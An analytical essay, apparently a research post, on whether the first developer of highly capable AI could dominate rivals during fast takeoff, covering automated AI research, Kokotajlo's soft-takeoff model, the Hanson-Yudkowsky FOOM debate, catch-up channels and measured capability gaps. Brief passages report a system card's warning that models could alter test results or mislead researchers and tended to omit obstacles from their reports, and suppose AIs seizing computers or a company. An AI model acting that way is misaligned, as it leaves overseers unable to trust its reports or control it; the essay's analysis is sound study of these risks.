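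Figures from inside Anthropic are also hard to interpret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company's report *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) found that Anthropic's average engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress in AI. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz was discussing a change in the trend line for Anthropic's models in his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He thought there was some chance the change merely reflected Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and shifting its focus.

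### What AI researchers can and cannot do

AI does best on research tasks with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues summarise system cards from 2026, which are the reports that developers publish with new models. According to these, models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but still failed most of the time at complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

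Open-ended research is harder. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) drew lessons from four attempts to have AI do research autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues report that they found various weaknesses, both in research taste (judging which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate. Si and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result for generating ideas, with AI-generated research ideas earning high ratings compared with human ones.

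AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. In July 2026, METR tested how much an agent could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent speed-up. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running AI researchers for longer brings rapidly diminishing returns. However, the result comes from a single run, and newer models may not stop at the same point.

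There is already some reason to think so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from July 2026, reported that none of the models it covered reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November, OpenAI concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold, the first of its publicly released models to do so, and that the related GPT-6.2 Sol does not. One test was again to speed up the training of a small language model, and Mowshowitz calls Astra's improvement on it a huge jump.

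A developer can also check the answers to the other tests. The models had to find out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed, write faster programs for its chips, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget and compete on machine-learning problems. Mowshowitz thinks these tests are informative enough only when combined with experience from using the model inside the company. A High rating therefore shows that Astra can do a good deal of useful research work, but not that r exceeds 1 or that the model can replace the researchers who decide what to work on.

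Astra and Sol also scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, although only one of them met the threshold. If two models with such different research abilities can score so similarly, the index is a rather poor basis for calculating the extra effort per point. Progress towards automated research could be faster than the index indicates.

OpenAI still distinguishes between AI that helps with research and AI that runs it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wrote in September 2026 that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". But Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to it. He wants developers to be able to coordinate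 a slowdown when they need more time for safety. Self-improvement might therefore proceed more slowly than the technology allows, if developers choose to slow it down.

Forecasters disagree about the timing, partly because they are predicting different things. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its successor without help. The study's forecasts and Clark's could both be right, because an AI might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress if chips remained a limit.

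### A jump in some abilities and not others

An acceleration may also stop early or be confined to a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed.

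They also distinguish narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Automated research is likely to advance fastest where an AI can check its own answers, as in programming and mathematics. The feedback loop needs only these narrow abilities to continue, so a developer could have AI that improved its own algorithms very quickly but was still mediocre at running a factory or planning a military campaign.

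Such a narrow jump would be a weaker basis for dominance than the word "superintelligence" suggests, but it might broaden. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise its test scores, discovers how to learn from much less data. It could then quickly pick up other skills, including ones nobody had trained it for. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, though that also depends on how quickly rivals can follow.

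The loop could also make misalignment more likely. If AI does most of the research, it helps decide how developers train and test the next model. The GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about its experiments. Such work might look normal and do no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety of every later model. Both GPT-6.2 models were already more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A slow loop would give people time to find such faults between generations, but in a fast one a developer might train several generations with the same fault before anyone noticed.

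## How faster progress changes the gap between the first and second developer

Fast progress helps the first developer dominate only if it increases that developer's advantage over the second. It can increase the leader's lead in capability while leaving its lead in clock time unchanged or even shortening it.

Suppose two developers follow the same capability curve, with the second always three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, they are twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times as capable.

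If effective compute is what doubles, we can roughly convert these ratios into points on the capabilities index that Cunningham and colleagues use. A 1.2-fold lead equals about one point and an 8-fold lead about 14. A three-month lead could therefore be barely noticeable or almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

The effect on the gap also depends on why progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and capability goes from doubling every year to doubling every month. If each developer speeds up once its own AI is good enough to take over the research, the leader speeds up three months before the follower. It completes three doublings in that time, so its capability lead grows from 1.2-fold to 8-fold while its clock-time lead stays at three months. If both developers speed up on the same day, perhaps because somebody has published a better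 method, the capability lead stays at 1.2-fold, but the clock-time lead shrinks from three months to about a week.

### Hoarded and public ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could become dominant even without a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. People had told him that no project could dominate in such a world, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

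He replied with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish them. A project can use its own unpublished ideas and all published ones. The project with the most unpublished ideas can therefore use more ideas than any other project, even if the others together discover far more.

For example, suppose ten developers share 1,000 public ideas. The leader has another 100 of its own, the second developer has 60 and the other eight have 50 each. In a year, each developer discovers one new idea for every ten it can already use, and publishes none of them. The leader discovers 110 and the other nine discover 946 in total, but the second developer discovers only 106 of those, so the leader's advantage over it grows from 40 ideas to 44.

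In the model, the objection fails if the rivals work separately. If they pooled their private ideas at the start, they would have up to 460, compared with the leader's 100. Kokotajlo expects pooling to be difficult because he thinks AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as a single project, so one project could still dominate. That is true, but a coalition of nine developers is hardly the runaway first mover that would undermine the argument from many deployers.

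Kokotajlo claimed that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough for dominance during the industrial era. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between 3 years and 0.3 years. He thought a project could stay that far ahead because secrets would still leak at roughly human speed and because investors tolerate losses. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at the time and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He concluded that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

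In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead, and its lead narrows to six months midway through the takeoff. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That requires progress to be 30 to 300 times faster, but the speeds he started with, 10 to 100 times faster, would make six months worth only 5 to 50 years. At the lower end, the lead would be far short of the 30 years he considered sufficient.

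### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later explained that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A lead of 100 ideas is worth a year if the follower gains 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks if the follower gains 1,000 a year. To stay a year ahead at the faster rate, the leader would have to increase its lead to 1,000 ideas.

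He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating one after the other on a ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. The same happens with developers if every project keeps all its ideas secret. In the example with ten developers, the leader pulls further ahead in ideas each year, but the second developer always needs about four and a half months to reach the leader's current level.

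Real developers also learn from published work. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public sources. In the car comparison, most of the leading car's acceleration now comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The leading car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

A rough calculation shows how much the gap depends on that percentage. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and both developers gain 100 ideas a year, so the follower is a year behind. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. Public ideas start reaching both developers faster at the same time, but the follower's own research speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader's research sped up.

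| Share of new ideas from a developer's own research | Clock-time lead after the speed-up | Lead in ideas after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 weeks | 100 |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 110 |
| 30% | 7 weeks | 137 |
| 50% | 9 weeks | 182 |
| 90% | 27 weeks | 526 |
| 100% | 52 weeks | 1,000 |

The leader loses most of its lead in calendar time even if it does half of the work itself. It keeps a lead of more than six months only if outsiders do almost none of the work.

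Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. He advised against including his original essay in a collection of the year's best posts, and told a commenter that the correction led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". He still thought technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common and that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era.

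He also allowed for a takeoff that takes several years but is very uneven. He thought a single company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the table, a company with that share keeps only seven weeks of its one-year lead. Those seven weeks equal about 1.4 years of progress at the old speed, so its lead has grown, but not by much. For him to be right, a 30 per cent share would therefore have to bring other benefits, such as attracting the best researchers and most of the investment.

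### Whether dominance depends on ideas or on time

One commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. He answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was a bit "janky". He had assumed that dominance depended on the lead in clock time, and separately that the lead needed would shrink as progress sped up.

Suppose a developer needs to be 300 ideas ahead to dominate, but is only 100 ahead. At 100 ideas a year, it needs a three-year lead and has a one-year lead. At 1,000 ideas a year, it needs about 16 weeks and has about five. It still has only a third of the lead it needs, because faster progress shortens both by the same factor. If the commenter is right, the speed of progress alone doesn't determine whether the first developer can dominate.

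This undermines Kokotajlo's original argument and part of his correction. The outcome depends on whether the leader gets further ahead in ideas, so it isn't enough to point out that a short lead is worth more when progress is fast, or that fast progress shortens leads. In the table, the leader reaches a lead of 300 only if developers get about three quarters or more of their new ideas from their own research.

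Kokotajlo suggested checking this against history. If dominance depends on ideas, a country should have needed proportionally fewer years of technological lead as the number of ideas produced per year rose. He knew of no data that would confirm this. Counting ideas would be difficult, since a single discovery may matter more than a thousand small improvements.

Another commenter pointed out that developers don't all work on the same abilities. Progress on a new ability may be fast at first and then slow down once the easy discoveries have been made, so one company may be far ahead in one field and behind in another. A large lead in designing algorithms might not help a developer with manufacturing or persuasion.

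Even if dominance depends on ideas, clock time matters for anything that AI can't speed up much. A leader that needs six months to build a factory can't finish it during a five-week lead, however many ideas it has. Clock time also determines when the next deployment draw happens. If the follower deploys as soon as it reaches the dangerous threshold, a leader with a five-week lead has five weeks to prevent a second draw. A speed-up could give the leader much stronger AI than the follower but still leave too little time to stop the follower from deploying.

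### Hanson and Yudkowsky on outgrowing the world

The objection Kokotajlo was answering goes back to a debate that began in 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "FOOM", Yudkowsky's name for a fast and local increase in an AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which "fast" means weeks or hours and the AI becomes far smarter than anything else around. It could then quickly make technological advances that would take humans decades.

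In *Friendliness Factors*, part of the exchange that followed Hanson (2008), Hanson estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 per cent.

They disagreed less about how fast the world as a whole might change. Hanson counted four earlier transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from these, he expected another transition that would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double somewhere between every week and every month. He expected this growth to be spread across the world economy, not to come from a single AI that left everyone else behind.

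Yudkowsky didn't trust the extrapolation because human brains working at human speed had produced all the recent trends, and he saw no reason for them to continue once much faster minds were doing the work. He claimed that progress should speed up but did not try to predict by how much. Hanson himself gave a 25 to 50 per cent chance that his historical series would not continue roughly as before.

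Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect faster progress than past trends suggest, but faster minds could speed up every developer. He thought one might get ahead of the others because of "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Doug Engelbart did not. Engelbart invented the computer mouse and hoped that computers would help people design better computers. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of humans with tools.

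Some of the other factors Yudkowsky considers would help followers. Several actors can use the same good design unless something such as a patent prevents them, and competitors with similar values are more likely to share information. But an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs out of them. A leader might therefore find it easier to hoard computing power than ideas.

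In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson argues that a local takeoff would require one team to improve far faster than all the others combined, even though they would have AI too. A team that is tiny on a global scale would have to find a big improvement to its AI, which would then help it find several more. Within hours to months, the team and its AI would have to become better than the rest of the world put together at innovating or at stealing resources. It wouldn't be enough for machines to become very smart soon, or for a world full of smart machines to innovate much faster than ours.

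That condition is harder to meet than being ahead of every other project, which is all Kokotajlo's model shows. A developer with slightly better AI than each of its nine rivals could still lose to them if they worked together. But a developer could also become dominant without outgrowing the world. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, probably after its own AIs have taken control of the company. The company would then have the government's resources without having to produce them.

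Hanson was still sceptical in 2023, when he put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent in *What are reasonable AI fears?* He argues that very large single advances are rare, and so are technologies that improve a wide range of abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should therefore be rarer still. This is a fair argument from past experience, but some of these features could share a cause. For instance, if AI took over AI research, it could produce large improvements in many abilities and also reduce the number of people who could leak them.

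His estimate is also for a scenario in which, besides a developer becoming dominant, the AI turns into an agent, its goals change radically and its owners fail to notice. Someone could therefore accept this estimate and still believe that a developer with a well-behaved AI had a much better chance of outgrowing its rivals.

### Whether any small lead grows without limit

Some recent writers make a stronger claim than Kokotajlo did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that once AI has automated AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, so even a small lead would become insurmountable. That paper is reporting other people's views, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself argues that the leader's advantage "can only grow" if the best AI produces the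 fastest improvements in AI.

This can be true of a capability lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains the mathematics for whole economies. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. If growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising as the economy gets larger, the larger economy pulls away. Forethought illustrates this with

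Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's size at the start, t is time and k sets the speed of growth.

We can use the same equation for two AI developers. Let the leader start with a capability of 1 and the follower with 0.8, and let k be 0.1 per month.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's capability lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25-fold | 2.5 months |
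| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5-fold | 2.5 months |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5-fold | 2.5 months |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 26-fold | 2.5 months |

The capability lead grows without limit because the leader's capability approaches infinity in month 10. But the follower is on the same curve, two and a half months behind. If 100 is the highest capability that the technology allows, the leader reaches it in month 9.9 and the follower catches up in month 12.4. The leader would be at least 3.5 times as capable for only about three months. Its small lead would be insurmountable only if it used those months to stop the follower.

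In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one participant estimated that in a takeoff as fast as the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. A difference that large would require effective compute to double about every nine days. At its recent growth of roughly 13-fold a year, a six-month lead gives less than a fourfold difference.

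The claim that the gap can only grow also assumes that the developer with the best AI makes the fastest progress. A follower with more chips might progress faster. Suppose research effort is the quality of the AI multiplied by the number of chips that run it. A leader with AI twice as good but a tenth as many chips would then have a fifth of the follower's research effort. Another participant in the discussion thought a six-month lead could be enough to outgrow the world. He imagined Israel having such a lead with 5 per cent of the world's computing power, but conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quite fast.

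Trade can help the followers too. In Forethought's model, the larger trading bloc outgrows the smaller one. If a country with 25 per cent of world output stopped trading to keep its technology to itself, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others on its own. For a country that doesn't start with a large technological lead, this comes close to Hanson's condition that the leader must beat everyone else combined.

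A company that kept everything secret would also give up revenue. RAND, a research organisation, suggests that an early lead becomes lasting when capability, real-world use and reinvestment reinforce one another. A company that sells nothing has no profits to reinvest, so it depends on its investors. It could sell access to its AI without revealing how the AI works, but customers might learn from its outputs.

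Forethought also finds it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first have to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company acquired $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimates that the capital would double only once a year just after AI becomes able to do human work in general, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. In a later note, Forethought considers success more plausible than this calculation suggests, because the race to build physical capital would begin after the software explosion, when the company would have much stronger AI to design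 its robots.

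## How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has held it for 100 days. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, counts 17 models that led it between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

A dominant first mover stops further deployments only if it acts before its rivals catch up. Rivals have caught up quickly in recent years, but during that time leaders sold access to most of their best models and got only modest help from AI in their own research. A fast takeoff might change both conditions.

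### How followers learn from leaders

A published method saves followers the work of discovering it. Even a release without technical details helps, because it proves that something is possible and other developers then put more effort into it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several developers followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of the computing power that o1 did, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

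Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets but not a person's general skill and experience. These moves don't always help followers, since the richest developers can hire from everyone else. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

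A follower can also send the leader's model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its ability. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97 per cent, but only 34 per cent on a test of graduate-level science where R1 scored 72. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power. How much distillation contributed to any one model is hard to measure. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it played at most a small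 part in the success of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026.

Theft is the only one of these methods that could give a follower the leader's current system without the leader's consent. The thief must copy the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies can't currently prevent theft by a state. They cite a five-level security scale, on which level 5 means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. A thief also needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it, or it will fall behind again as soon as the leader trains a successor.

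Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, notes that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can never withdraw downloaded copies.

Finally, a given capability takes less computing power to reproduce over time. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and both increase theirs 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the follower can match the leader's current model after about 11 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team estimates that efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up. At those rates, the follower needs five to six and a half months.

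Both estimates could be right, because followers can train on the leader's outputs and are aiming for a level that someone has already reached. The faster estimate fits the record better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two points of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. It used about an eleventh of the training compute that Epoch AI speculatively assigns to GPT-5.

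### Which of these would speed up in a fast takeoff

If AI takes over the research, it could read a rival's papers and test the methods in them much faster than people can. Reproducing AlphaFold 2 might then take days or weeks instead of seven months. But the follower would still have to train its own model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example length for a training run. At that length, a follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would still be three months behind, unless better algorithms had shortened the run.

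Hiring would stay slow, because people need time to change jobs and settle in. It would also matter less if AI did most of the research, since the newest ideas might be in AI agents' records rather than in people's heads. A developer could limit access to those records more easily than it can stop an employee from resigning.

Distillation could speed up, since a follower can collect billions of tokens by running many requests in parallel. But distillation depends on the leader continuing to sell access. A leader that keeps its best model private loses that revenue but gives its rivals no new outputs to train on.

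Stealing the leader's model could be the fastest way to catch up. Breaking in may take months of preparation, but a model doesn't take longer to copy just because it is more capable. AI could help a rival break in and run the stolen model. It could also help the leader defend itself, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows which side would benefit more. They add that a rival facing defeat might sabotage the leader instead.

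The cost of matching a capability would fall faster if algorithmic progress sped up, but only for developers that have the new algorithms. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, followers have to make their own, and they may well be trying to. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a Beijing technology forum in March 2026 that developers could already see a practical path to AI that improves itself (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

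A leader in a fast takeoff could therefore close most of these channels by hiding its methods and its best model. Theft would be much harder to prevent, and the leader couldn't stop a rival with enough chips from starting its own feedback loop.

### Whether a lead can last

Abiri uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the belief that a short burst of speed can produce a lasting technological gap. Its supporters expect the gap to last because data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls keep advanced chips from rivals, and customers find it expensive to leave a platform with AI already built in.

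He argues that the recent record contradicts them. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap narrowed from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

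These figures exaggerate how much followers gained. When the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the gap shrinks because the leader has little room to improve, and a harder test might show a large gap again. A difference in scores also doesn't measure how many months behind a follower is. But Abiri is right that ten times the resources did not give the United States a lead of several years.

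Epoch AI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same disparity. It considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that copying and distillation can fully make up for a tenfold shortage. Developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from having to find out what works. The leader also benefits from spillovers, since it can read its rivals' papers and download their open models.

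These positions are compatible if having a tenth of the leader's computing power keeps a follower several months behind but doesn't push it further back each year. Epoch AI suspects that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. The leader would then stay months ahead for as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

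Export controls could widen the gap between American and Chinese AI companies. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies face restrictions on foreign chips and are behind in making their own. They can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and DeepSeek has shown that restricted hardware can support strong models. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and is less certain after that. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has suggested that it may already be widening.

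Capital matters for the same reason, and a leader that keeps its strongest model secret earns less of it. It could still sell an older model, but cheap rivals would limit the price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, who says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

### The measured gaps

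Most published measurements give the time since the leader was as capable as the follower is now. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes the newest measurements in its list of findings.

| Comparison | Period or date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the American frontier, capabilities index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
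| Best open and best closed models, capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Two Chinese open models and the closed frontier, cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

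The gap was longer in the early days of chatbots. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is based on a generous definition of catching up. For each day of the period, Epoch AI finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations from resampled test results. If it needed a strictly higher score, the average gap would be six months.

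The seven-week figure for leading models, by contrast, makes leads look too short. It counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. It also tracks models instead of companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was replaced by OpenAI's o1, which led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months.

AISI tested how well the models could attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it.

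The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at cybersecurity even when it was released. Its gap on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the headline range. Followers seem to catch up sooner on short tasks than on long ones. This matters because taking control of anything would be a long task. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

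AISI found that the gap, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed, but it doesn't claim that followers will match newer models as quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured. Epoch AI's October reading, based on a different index, is closer to the upper end of AISI's range.

A follower can also catch up in general ability but remain behind in a dangerous one. Axios reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several benchmarks, and Axios presented this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American governments'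 AI testing institutes found the model well behind the leading American models at attacking software. Amodei's estimate was about that ability, so Kimi K3's release didn't refute it.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All of these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can use. Developers sometimes hold back a stronger finished model for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Its index lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but neither has a score.

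Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in their software. According to Chow, the public got access to Mythos in June, about two months later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The spike suggests that a withheld model can already give a small group a useful advantage, though it doesn't prove that Mythos found the flaws.

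If the leader kept its models secret for two months and followers released theirs immediately, a four-month lag between public releases would mean a six-month lead. But followers may also hold models back, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lead.

Even for released models, public benchmarks may understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could mean a real lag of nearly eight. However, some testers may have made the private gap look larger by running open models through outside hosting companies that degraded their performance.

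Backward-looking gaps also don't immediately show a sudden jump by the leader, which matters for a fast takeoff. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that it matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by June scored 60. If a leader doubled its capability overnight, the follower's backward-looking gap would be the same the next morning, because the date when the leader was at the follower's level would not have changed. The gap would start to grow only as time passed without the follower advancing.

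The lead that matters for the next deployment is the one in clock time, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, and nobody can measure it in advance. The past record is also a poor guide to a world in which AI does most AI research. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that leading developers' gains from using their own models for research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected this to change within a few years, possibly widening the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

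### How many developers arrive within a year

If a new developer reached the dangerous threshold every four months, four could deploy within a year, the first in month 0 and the others in months 4, 8 and 12. A four-month lag between the best open and closed models doesn't establish that spacing, though, because several closed developers may reach the threshold during the lag and several open ones may reach it together.

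Counting the developers that reached a particular level gives a better estimate. GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index in August 2025. That score can stand in for a dangerous threshold, although GPT-5 was not a dangerous system in the sense used here. Scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 show that at least five other developers reached 150 within about eight and a half months.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Months after GPT-5 | Score |
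|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 150.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 | 153.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6.0 | 155.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 | 150.2 |

The exact order is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell a tenth of a point short of GPT-5's score in November, and Z.ai fell short by even less in April. Both gaps are far smaller than the margin of error, so either developer could count as having matched GPT-5. Counting Anthropic's November result would make its date more than two months earlier, and counting Z.ai would raise the number of developers to seven.

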